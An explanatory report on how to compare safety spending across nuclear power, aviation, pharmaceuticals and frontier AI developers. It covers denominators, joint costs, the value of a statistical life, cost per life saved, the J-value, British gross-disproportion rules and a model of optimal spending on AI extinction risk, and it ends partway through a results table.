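# Metrics for comparing safety investment across high-risk industries and AI developers

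## What counts as safety investment, and what makes it hard to compare

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power that an organisation spends, or the delay it accepts, to reduce harm. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers, drug companies and developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all say they invest heavily in safety, but there is no agreed measure for comparing them. Analysts can count what a company puts in, such as its safety budget, its safety staff or the months it waits for a regulator. They can also look at what insurers charge to cover the risk, compare the cost of a precaution with the value people place on a small cut in their risk of death, or count accidents. All of these measures work better within one industry than across several, because industries differ in what can go wrong, who can stop a dangerous product and who pays afterwards.

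### The four industries

In nuclear power the main hazard is a release of radioactive material, which can harm people and make land unusable well beyond the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each American plant and can suspend or revoke the licence. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out in advance who pays for an accident. Plant owners buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims exceed that, owners nationwide contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor in the scheme. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, based on 95 reactors and a 5 percent surcharge, and the industry's liability is capped there. Any further loss falls on taxpayers if Congress provides more money, and otherwise on the victims. The 1979 accident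 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurance pools about $71 million, well within the limit.

Civil aviation has a more limited worst case, a crash that kills several hundred people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before US airlines can fly it, and it can ground a type already in service. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020, after two crashes killed 346 people. Oversight also covers onboard software. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software standard DO-178C requires documentation throughout a program's life, which lets regulators audit the software. Airlines and manufacturers compensate crash victims, largely through commercial insurance.

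A drug can injure the people who take it, or fail to work and leave them untreated. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial, refuse approval or withdraw it later. Patients bear the harm first and may then sue. Merck took its painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004 because the drug raised the risk of heart attack and stroke, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits.

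Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort hazards by cause: people may misuse a model to build weapons or attack computer networks, a model may pursue goals its makers did not intend, or the spread of AI may damage society without any one system misbehaving. The harm ranges from a single victim to human extinction. For the most part, only the developer can stop the product. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear energy, food, drugs and aviation, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. The European Union is a partial exception because its AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model and fine one that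 refuses. The United States has no AI counterpart to the Price-Anderson pool. Victims must sue under ordinary negligence law, and Kierans and colleagues argue that developers' secrecy about their safety practices makes liability hard to establish.

### Inputs, outcomes and denominators

An input measure records what a company puts into safety, such as spending or staff. An outcome measure records the harm or near-harm that results, such as accidents per flight. Outcome measures are closer to what people care about, but they are informative only when there are enough events to count. If Anyone Builds It's campaign page *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated* contrasts AI companies with US air traffic controllers, who handle over 44,000 flights a day with about one fatal accident a year. Aviation has enough events to calculate such a rate, but no AI catastrophe has happened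 so far, and a reckless industry that had been lucky would have the same record as a careful one. Comparisons between the two industries therefore have to rely more on input measures.

Raw inputs mostly reflect the size of the company, so analysts divide them by a total such as revenue, research spending or staff. The choice of denominator can determine the result, as the worked example below shows.

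The numerator is also hard to measure because many outlays are joint costs, which serve both safety and production and cannot be cleanly divided between them.

### Three kinds of joint cost

A reactor's containment building, an airtight shell of steel and concrete, serves both safety and production. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defines it entirely by its safety function, as an "essentially leak-tight barrier" against the uncontrolled release of radioactivity, but it also supports the system that supplies the steam the plant needs to generate electricity. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) examined why the cost of these buildings in the US more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety inspection and quality control that interrupted work on site. Roughly another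 30 percent came from research and development, including a redesign that cools the reactor with less action by operators in an emergency. The engineers behind the redesign also wanted a simpler building, and the researchers could not strictly separate that aim from safety. The rest of the increase came from falling productivity that no rule directly required. An accountant could therefore defend counting 30 percent of the increase as safety spending, or 60 percent, or more.

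The cost of a clinical trial is even harder to divide between safety and other purposes. The company gives its drug to one group of volunteers and a placebo or an existing treatment to another. The same visits and blood tests show both whether the drug works and whether it does harm. Only the extras, such as additional patients or longer follow-up to catch rare side effects, are clearly for safety. Because the FDA will not approve a new drug without evidence that it works, a company would pay for most of the trial even if it did not care about patients' safety.

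In AI, work that can improve safety serves production to an even greater degree. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it on human judgements of its answers so that it learns to follow instructions. This second stage can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a product people will buy. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model with this extra training and 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), to those of a model with 175 billion parameters and no such training. A developer would pay for most of this work for commercial reasons alone. Some of it may even reduce safety, because a model that follows instructions well can also follow harmful ones well.

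One way to split a joint cost is to estimate what the company would have spent if safety did not matter to it, and to count only the excess. This test counts much of the cost of the containment building as safety investment, a modest part of the cost of the trial, and very little of the cost of the instruction training, even though all three reduce harm. The estimate also depends on a guess about hypothetical spending that cannot be observed.

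Developers can instead adopt a convention and publish it. Anthropic did this for compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run AI models. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, the company put the safety share of its AI research compute at about 6 percent in a sample week in July 2026. When compute served safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. This rule is cautious, and a rival that chose the opposite rule could report a higher share for identical work.

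### A worked example

Suppose that a nuclear plant operator and an AI developer publish the following accounts. Both companies are invented.

| | Plant operator | AI developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Total spending | $0.8 billion | $13 billion |
| Safety spending | $120 million | $600 million |
| Safety as a share of revenue | 12% | 12% |
| Safety as a share of total spending | 15% | 4.6% |

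Three arithmetically correct comparisons give different results. The developer spends five times as many dollars on safety as the plant, both spend the same share of revenue, and the plant devotes more than three times as large a share of its spending to safety.

The two percentages differ because the developer spends $8 billion more than it earns, with investors covering the difference. Its revenue is small relative to its spending, so dividing by revenue makes its safety investment look larger. The share of revenue can also fall without any cut to safety work. If sales double next year and nothing else changes, it drops to 6 percent.

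The comparison changes if the two companies treat joint costs differently. Suppose the developer reclassifies $300 million of its instruction training as safety work, which raises its safety spending to $900 million. The plant operator stops counting $60 million of upkeep on structures that it needs for production anyway. Although neither company has changed its actual work, the developer now reports safety spending of 18 percent of revenue against the plant's 6 percent, and the plant's lead on share of spending shrinks to 7.5 percent against 6.9 percent.

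### Five questions to ask of any measure

1. Can safety be separated from other work? A narrow definition gives a tidy figure that leaves most of the subject out. American Action Forum's *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) reports ongoing regulatory costs of $7.4 million to $15.5 million a year per nuclear plant, mostly for paperwork, a category that has no place for the concrete in a containment building. Broader totals have the reverse fault. NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, puts the industry's capital spending at $5.44 billion in 2023, and it explains past swings in that total by safety upgrades together with licence extensions and projects to raise output.

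2. Can outsiders check the figure? Nuclear and aviation regulators can inspect records, though they look for compliance and have little reason to audit a safety budget. Outsiders see less of AI companies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR later studied the speed of development inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. Those reviews dealt with automated research, but a review of safety spending would meet the same obstacle.

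3. Is the denominator comparable? Revenue means one thing for a utility with steady customers and another for a company living on investors' money. Compute has its own quirk. Anthropic cautions, as Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports, that safety research usually needs less compute than the training of very large models. A company could employ many safety researchers and still show a small share, and the share would shrink each time it trained a bigger model.

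4. Is the size of the hazard allowed for? Spending 12 percent of revenue on safety would be lavish for a bakery and might be reckless for a company whose product could help someone start a pandemic. A percentage carries no information about how likely the harm is or how many people it would reach.

5. Can a firm raise the figure without making anything safer? Relabelling is the easy way, but waste works too. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite interviews which found that craft workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and workflow. A measure that counts the cost of safety-grade construction counts those idle hours. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes plants that builders had to rework midway as standards rose, and says that nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

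Safety investment could be worse than wasted if it buys a real improvement but total risk still rises, and no input measure would detect this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### Why people want the comparison, and why equal effort may be the wrong standard

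Regulators would like to know whether a company's resources are going where policy is meant to direct them. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, governments should give companies incentives to move resources out of the riskiest research and into work that makes further automation safer. Governments would then need a way to tell whether companies had moved the resources. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic gives a related reason for publishing its compute figures, which is to improve visibility for the public, third parties and governments.

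Investors can lose money if a serious accident ruins a company, and Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing in November 2026. The nuclear industry offers some precedent. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they govern risk, as well as on whether they meet the legal minimum.

Comparisons of safety investment are also used for public accountability. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people working on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in their roles looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Such a comparison is easy to grasp, but it can lead readers to assume that the two sums should be closer, which needs an argument.

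Suppose another $10 million would prevent one death a century at the invented plant and ten deaths a year at the invented developer. The money should go to the developer, whatever percentages the two already report. The usual economic rule is to spend until the last dollar buys the same reduction in harm everywhere, so industries with different hazards will spend very different shares on safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* applies similar reasoning to AI and bases the justified spending on the size of the risk and the value of the lives exposed to it.

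People disagree enormously about the size of the AI hazard, so 4.6 percent of spending will seem generous to those who think the hazard negligible and absurdly low to those who expect a catastrophe. They can compare effort without first settling that disagreement, which is probably the best reason to make the comparison. A company's own choice of how much to spend cannot settle it, because companies do not bear all of the loss. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson cap limits what the nuclear industry pays but not the harm.

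Equal effort would also be an odd benchmark for comparing old and new industries, because mature industries have already paid for much of their safety knowledge, which is now built into designs, standards and training. An airline that buys a certified jet benefits from decades of crash investigation, but hardly any of the cost of that work appears in the airline's safety budget.

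## The value of a statistical life and the cost per life saved

People need a unit of harm to allocate spending so that the last dollar buys the same reduction in harm everywhere, and economists usually count expected deaths. They use two figures that are easy to confuse because both are in dollars per life. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. The cost per life saved is the cost of a safety measure divided by the number of deaths that analysts expect it to prevent. VSL is a benchmark for what a risk reduction is worth, and a company's VSL could be $10 million even if it spent nothing on safety. Only the cost per life saved can measure effort, because it describes actual spending.

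### Deriving the value of a statistical life

Suppose that each of 100,000 workers accepts an extra $100 a year for a job that adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of death. Each year, the added risk will kill one of them on average, and together they will receive an extra $10 million. Their value of a statistical life (VSL) is therefore $10 million. Dividing one worker's $100 by the added risk of 0.00001 gives the same answer.

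The $10 million figure in this example does not mean that anyone agreed to die for that amount. Guidance for US Coast Guard economists explains that a VSL of $13.2 million corresponds to about $132 for a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, and that it does not put a price on any particular person's life. The arithmetic holds only for small risks, so a worker who accepts $100 for a 1-in-100,000 risk would not necessarily accept $5 million for a 50% chance of dying.

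Economists estimate the $100 in two ways. In a wage study, they compare pay and death rates across many occupations and estimate how much more the dangerous jobs pay, after adjusting for education, experience and other differences between workers. If a job pays $500 more per year than an otherwise similar job and has 5 more deaths per 100,000 workers each year, the implied VSL is again $10 million. The method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from, which is doubtful for many people who do dangerous work.

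The alternative is to ask people in a survey what they would pay for a small reduction in risk. Surveys can cover people who don't have risky jobs, but the answers are hypothetical, and most people have no practice in pricing a 1 in 100,000 change in risk. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, notes that Britain and most other countries that set a value rely on surveys, while the United States leans more on wages. He considered the problems of wage studies "no less serious" than those of surveys.

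*Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value* (Thomas and Waddington, 2019) traces the UK value of a statistical life to the opinions of 167 people surveyed in 1997. The investigators asked people to put a money value on a non-fatal injury, then used hypothetical choices to link that injury to a worse one and finally to death. Thomas and Waddington argue that the survey's own data show this chain of steps to be invalid. They are promoting a rival method, but 167 people is a small sample for a figure used to set safety spending across a country.

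### What agencies use now

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the March 2026 update of the web page for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it each year for inflation and growth in real incomes. The FAA is part of the department, so the same value applies to new rules for airlines and aircraft makers.

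British agencies call their equivalent the value of a prevented fatality. *Fatal flaws in UK Government's price of a life* (2019) put it at about £1.8 million and counted at least eight agencies that used it, including the Department for Transport and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The US transport figure for that year was $10.9 million, more than four times as much at the exchange rate of the time, so a safety device that passes a cost-benefit test in the US could fail the same test in Britain. Values also vary within Britain, because the health service approves treatments by a price per year of healthy life. *Valuing mortality risk reductions and health improvements* (2026) proposes a framework for making decisions consistent across departments.

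Recent changes mostly concern how governments apply these values. On 12 January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on combustion turbines and announced that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Under President Biden, the agency had estimated that its particle rule would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent, Newsday reports. The agency now considers such estimates falsely precise and plans to resume monetising these benefits once its models improve. A spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that not monetising an effect was different from not considering it.

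*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, rejects this reasoning point by point. It argues that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis and that the usual remedy is to publish a range. That seems right, because if an agency counts a rule's costs in dollars but leaves out the deaths, readers cannot work out a cost per life.

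Two other American changes restored older methods. On 24 February, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 guidance, which had valued the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, up to about $26 million (PolicyRisk, *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*). The commission said that the guidance departed from federal practice and looked like a way to inflate benefits. The Trump administration also revoked the 2024 revision of Circular A-4, the White House's handbook for analysing regulations. Viscusi (2025) writes in *Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* that the revision had made it easier for proposed rules to pass a benefit-cost test.

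In Britain, HM Treasury promised in its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) to make clear that officials should not apply arbitrary thresholds to benefit-cost ratios. A project whose measured benefits are less than its costs is not necessarily poor value.

### From a benchmark to a record of spending

Cost per life saved has a simple formula:

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (expected deaths without the measure − expected deaths with it)

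If a $30 million guardrail cuts expected deaths on a road from 8 to 5 over the guardrail's lifetime, it costs $10 million per life saved. The US Department of Transportation would approve it, because $10 million is below the department's value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million.

The most expensive safety measure a company accepts and the cheapest it refuses, per life saved, are a better guide to its effort than its average cost per life saved. A company could raise that average by buying useless equipment. Suppose one airline fits every device that costs less than $12 million per life saved and declines the rest, while another stops at $1 million. The first airline is trying harder, whatever their total budgets. However, companies seldom publish the measures they turned down.

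Governments do leave such records, because agencies publish analyses of rules, including some they never adopt. In the 1980s John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compiled a table of cost per life saved for federal regulations. LSU Law Center's *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations per Life Saved* reproduces it in 1984 dollars. Safer steering columns, required from 1967, saved an estimated 1,300 lives a year at $100,000 each. Heinzerling's *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* recounts that the highest figure in the table was $72 billion per life.

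### The five hundred interventions

The best-known collection of such figures is *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995). It draws on published economic analyses of 587 measures in the United States, including vaccinations, aircraft safety and limits on industrial chemicals. It reports each measure's net cost per year of life saved, adjusted to common definitions where possible. Counting years gives more weight to saving a child than to saving an 80-year-old.

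The median measure cost $42,000 per life-year. The medians by type of measure were far apart:

| Type of measure | Median cost per life-year saved |
|---|---:|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Prevention of fatal injuries | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2.8 million |

Some measures saved more money than they cost. The most expensive, a control on chloroform from paper mills, cost $99 billion per life-year saved. Tengs and John Graham, the first study's senior author, followed up on 185 of the measures. They calculated that moving the same money to the most effective uses could save 60,200 more lives a year, and Graham called the existing pattern "statistical murder".

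Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the underlying analyses and found that many of the expensive measures had never taken effect. Regulators had implemented none of the nine toxin controls among the ten costliest measures, and nobody had even proposed the chloroform control. In the follow-up study, 79 of the 90 environmental measures never took effect. Unimplemented measures, such as those for paper mills, therefore provide no existing spending that could be moved to vaccinations.

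Tengs replied that the follow-up had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of its 185 measures. Experts had told the researchers that firms might partly adopt a control even if no rule required it. Heinzerling thought it implausible that companies would voluntarily adopt controls costing millions of dollars per life-year, and her argument is stronger, particularly because the researchers did not publish their implementation figures. Tengs also said that their work was never an analysis of the regulatory system, and that critics who read it as one misrepresented it. But Graham had used it in Congress to argue for regulatory reform.

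The unimplemented rules are still useful for measuring effort. When an agency rejects a control that would cost $50 million per life-year, its decision is some evidence of the most it will ask industry to pay.

Heinzerling also found duplicates in the list, which is more damaging. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared twice because two analysts had studied them, one estimating $2.3 million per life-year and the other $51 million. A ban on one type of foam insulation appeared at both $11,000 and $220,000 per life-year. The two estimates for each measure differ by a factor of about 20, so a fivefold difference in cost per life between two industries may reflect only the choice of analyst.

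Researchers also dispute whether to discount future years of life. Tengs and Graham discounted them at 5 percent a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This makes controls on carcinogens look expensive, since cancers appear decades after exposure. Tengs argued that, without discounting, one could always save more lives by investing the money and spending it later. Heinzerling answered that the cost of saving lives may rise too, and that nobody can later remove pollution that people have already breathed. She also pointed out that, at 5 percent, a billion deaths 500 years from now count for less than one death today. The choice of discount rate would matter a great deal for any technology whose worst harms lie far in the future.

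No one seems to have repeated the whole exercise. The closest official successor covers only ten regulations from 1995 to 2000. OMB, the White House budget office, compiled it from agencies' own analyses and printed it with the 2003 federal budget, partly to illustrate the technical problems of such league tables. The finding that costs vary enormously probably holds, because researchers in Britain reached the same result with a different method.

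### The J-value

In *The extent of regulatory consensus on health and safety expenditure*, Thomas, Stupples and Alghaffar (2006) proposed the J-value (judgement value) as a common yardstick for safety spending in every industry. The J-value is the actual cost of a safety measure divided by the most it would be reasonable to spend on it. The limit is therefore 1, and a measure with a J-value of 3 costs three times the reasonable maximum.

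To find the reasonable maximum, they did not ask anyone about risk. They used an index of quality of life that rises with income and with life expectancy:

Q = G^q × X

Here G is national income per person, X is average remaining life expectancy (which analysts may discount for time), and q reflects how much people value income relative to time. A safety measure lengthens life, which raises X, but costs money, which lowers G. It is worth buying as long as Q does not fall.

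The researchers took q from working hours. They assumed that people have already chosen the balance of work and leisure that suits them best. If people spend one-eighth of their lifetime at work, q is one-eighth divided by seven-eighths, or one-seventh. For a measure that protects N people and lengthens each life by an average of ΔX, the J-value is then:

J = (yearly cost × q × X) ÷ (N × G × ΔX)

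Suppose income is £30,000, remaining life expectancy is 40 years, and a new filter at a chemical works gives each of 10,000 neighbours an average of 0.01 extra years, or about four days. Life expectancy rises by 0.025 percent. Dividing this by q shows that each neighbour could give up 0.175 percent of income, or £52.50 a year, and be no worse off. The most that could reasonably be spent for the whole group is therefore £525,000 a year. If the filter costs £1.05 million a year, its J-value is 2.

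Thomas and colleagues applied the method to rail, nuclear power, drugs and other fields, and found very large disparities, which Spackman summarises. Judged on lives saved alone, a system that automatically brakes trains at red signals was very poor value, and a more ambitious European signalling system was far worse. British Nuclear Fuels built plants to remove technetium-99, a radioactive substance, from its waste, although the cost was out of all proportion to the lives they would save. Several drugs under review by the health service were good value.

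These results put different industries on one scale, but they don't all measure the same thing. A drug that prolongs life is a company's product, and its J-value doesn't measure what the company spends on avoiding side effects, even if the value is good. The technetium plants had purposes other than preventing deaths, since neighbouring countries objected to technetium reaching their seas.

*J-value assessment of relocation measures following the nuclear power plant accidents* (Waddington et al., 2017) compared the cost of moving people with the life expectancy they would have lost to radiation had they stayed. It concluded that relocation was unjustified for 75 percent of the 335,000 people moved after Chernobyl and for all of the 160,000 moved after Fukushima. This assessment was made with hindsight, and officials at the time did not know how much radiation people would receive.

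Spackman, a former head of public expenditure economics at the Treasury, reviewed the J-value for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. He found it "too simplistic" to compete with established methods. He thought the value of reducing a risk should be based on people's attitudes to that risk, and he saw no clear advantage in using the J-value for policy. In its own summary, ONR describes the J-value as one of many ratios that could define value for money.

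Jones-Lee and Chilton (2017), in *Valuing safety*, objected more specifically that a method based only on life expectancy would miss many people's preference for being safer now. Thomas and Waddington quote the objection at length. The yearly risk of death is about 14 in 10,000 for a 40-year-old and 660 in 10,000 for an 80-year-old. For a 40-year-old, halving the risk at 80 would add about six times as much life expectancy as halving it this year, even allowing for the chance of dying before 80. Many people would still choose to halve it this year.

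Thomas and Waddington reply that the later cut in risk is 40 times larger and would cost much more, so acting now would score better on the J-value. This is a fair point about real projects, but it does not show whether people value equal gains in life expectancy equally.

The claim that the J-value is "fully objective" is also too strong. A 2009 revision raised q from about 0.143 to 0.183, which by itself increases every J-value by 28 percent. The value of life that the method implies also depends on a discount rate that somebody has to choose. At a rate of zero, it was about three times the £1.22 million then used for British roads. At 2.5 percent, it was about twice the roads figure.

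None of the main participants is neutral, since Thomas developed the J-value and Jones-Lee and Chilton helped develop the survey method behind the official figure. Their disagreement may matter less for comparing industries than it appears, because applying the same mistaken value of life to every industry would not change their ranking. An error in the estimated gain in life expectancy would not cancel out like this.

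### Gross disproportion in Britain

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which demands more than balancing costs against benefits. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* explains that the nuclear industry usually calls this duty ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The 2026 consultation edition of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps the duty.

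Under the usual test, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The 1949 ruling in *Edwards v National Coal Board* defined the cost as money, time or trouble, which is close to what this report means by safety investment. ONR does not consider whether an operator can afford the measure, so a small company must meet the same standard as a large one.

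The 1974 Act gives no number for "grossly". *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* (2021), a presentation to the French radiation protection society (SFRP), gives ONR's position as a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and between 2 and 10 for risks to the public. The factors go back to J. Locke, a former head of HSE.

Suppose a new barrier at a nuclear site is expected to prevent 0.1 deaths among the public over its lifetime. At £1.8 million per life, the benefit is £180,000. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, the operator could refuse to pay more than that. With a factor of 10, the operator must pay up to £1.8 million, or £18 million per life saved. HSE has also doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer, the main long-term danger from radiation. If both adjustments applied, the limit would be £36 million per life saved.

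A British nuclear operator can therefore have a cost per life saved many times that of a road authority simply by obeying the law. The operator may never calculate this figure, because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) starts from what good plants already do and accepts cost-benefit analysis only as one part of a safety case.

### Where cost per life misleads

Cost per life saved works best for frequent accidents that kill one or two people at a time. Serious nuclear accidents are rare but can kill many people. For example, a backup cooling system might cost $50 million, last 40 years and cut the chance of a major radioactive release by 90 percent. The release would kill 1,000 people, but nothing like it has happened at this kind of plant. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects operators to count such risks as long as they are reasonably foreseeable, so engineers estimate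 the chance of a release by combining the failure rates of pumps and valves with rates of human error.

If they put the original chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, the system saves an expected 3.6 lives at about $14 million each, just within the US transport department's VSL. At 1 in 100,000, it saves an expected 0.36 lives at about $139 million each, which looks far too expensive. Operating experience is unlikely to show which estimate is right, because even at the higher risk, 95 such reactors would have roughly a two-in-three chance of running for 40 years without a release.

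A high cost per life saved can also be a sign of past success. Suppose a factory spends $9 million to cut expected deaths from 10 to 1, at $1 million per life, then another $9 million to cut them from 1 to 0.1, at $10 million per life. The second project costs ten times as much per life because the first had already prevented most of the deaths. A factory that had done nothing could still save lives at $1 million each, and a careless reader might mistake that low cost for evidence of better safety performance.

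Reducing a small risk can still cost little per life saved. Aviation has some of the smallest risks that regulators have tackled. A study cited in a 2013 submission to the Senate Judiciary Committee estimated the yearly risk from the lack of emergency floor lighting on aircraft at about 2.2 in 100 million. Morrall's table lists a similar initial risk, 6.5 in 100 million, for the FAA's 1985 rule on cabin fires. That rule cost only $200,000 per life saved, because the equipment was cheap and protected many passengers.

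Cost per life saved also fails to capture the value of preventing harms other than death. The Three Mile Island accident led to large insurance claims, but nobody has shown that it killed anyone. If an operator had prevented it, the cost per life saved would have been undefined, because there were no lives to divide by. The same is true when a drug company prevents blindness or an AI developer stops its model from helping fraudsters.

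Analysts can convert other harms into the same unit. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values injuries on the same scale as deaths. Industrial companies use a cruder method. PSM Report's *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, a post on industrial plant safety, describes a typical chart for ranking hazards that puts a worker's death on the same level as a financial loss of $10 million or more. The post notes that teams rarely discuss the judgement built into the chart. Conversion makes the total more complete, but the total then depends on how many injuries, or how many square miles of contaminated land, an analyst sets equal to one death.

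### The missing estimates in AI

A car maker can use records of thousands of crashes to estimate deaths with and without a safety measure. A drug company can estimate common side effects by comparing groups in a trial. AI developers rarely have either estimate, with or without a safety measure, for the harms that worry them most.

Suppose a developer spends $20 million a year on a filter to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons, and that an attack would kill 10,000 people.

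| Yearly chance without the filter | Yearly chance with the filter | Expected lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | $4 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 | $400 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | undefined |

In the last row, attackers switch to another company's model. The developer spends the same amount in all three rows, yet the filter could be a bargain, a very expensive precaution or a complete waste.

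Testing can narrow part of the gap. The developer can ask the model thousands of dangerous questions and report, for example, that the filter blocks 95 percent of them. To estimate the lives saved, it would also need to know how many people would try to cause harm, how many would succeed with the model's help, and how many would have succeeded without it. The economist Charles Jones, whose modelling supports spending at least 1 percent of US national income on AI risk, told Gilson (2026) that "we don't quite know what the risk is". Gilson also lists the effectiveness of the precautions as unknown.

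For common and less serious harms, a developer could measure a safeguard's effect much better by giving it to a random half of its users and comparing reports of fraud or self-harm in each half, as in a drug trial. The results would mostly cover harms short of death. For catastrophes, any cost per life saved that an AI developer published today would mainly reflect its own guess about the risk, and a developer that wanted to look efficient would have a reason to guess high.

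## How much spending on AI risk a value per life would justify

AI developers lack the estimates needed to calculate a cost per life saved, but an economist can assume a range of values for them and calculate how much spending each would justify. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, did this for the worst case, in which AI kills everyone. He concluded that under most assumptions the United States could justify spending at least 1 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) every year on reducing this risk. However, his full model appears to contain a mismatch of units that changes the answer.

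### The simple calculation

Jones assumes a VSL of $10 million and a 1 percent chance that AI causes human extinction over the next two decades. He treats this like any other 1 percent risk of death, so avoiding it is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. He counts only people alive today.

US output is about $86,000 per person, so $100,000 is more than a year of output per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6 percent of output, which Jones rounds down to 5 percent. If the danger were only ten years away, the yearly figure would double.

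The $100,000 is a willingness to pay, meaning the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk for certain. No spending can guarantee that, so Jones built a model that also accounts for how much the spending reduces the risk.

### The model

A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period of T years. The person chooses x to maximise:

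u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming c, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in expected survival:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, Jones can rewrite this condition as:

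s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The term η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a value of $10 million per life makes v about 180. With η at 0.01 and the risk at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. Jones regards these inputs as low, but nobody has measured η.

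For the full version he needs a curve that relates spending to risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on it. In his baseline case, he assumes that half would disappear and that φ is also half. A year's GDP therefore cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP cuts it only to 0.625 percent.

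The baseline period is ten years. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left at the end of it, so Jones reduces the $10 million to $7.5 million. He also discounts the future by about 1 percent a year.

### The range of results

In the baseline case, the optimum is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year |
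|---|---:|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
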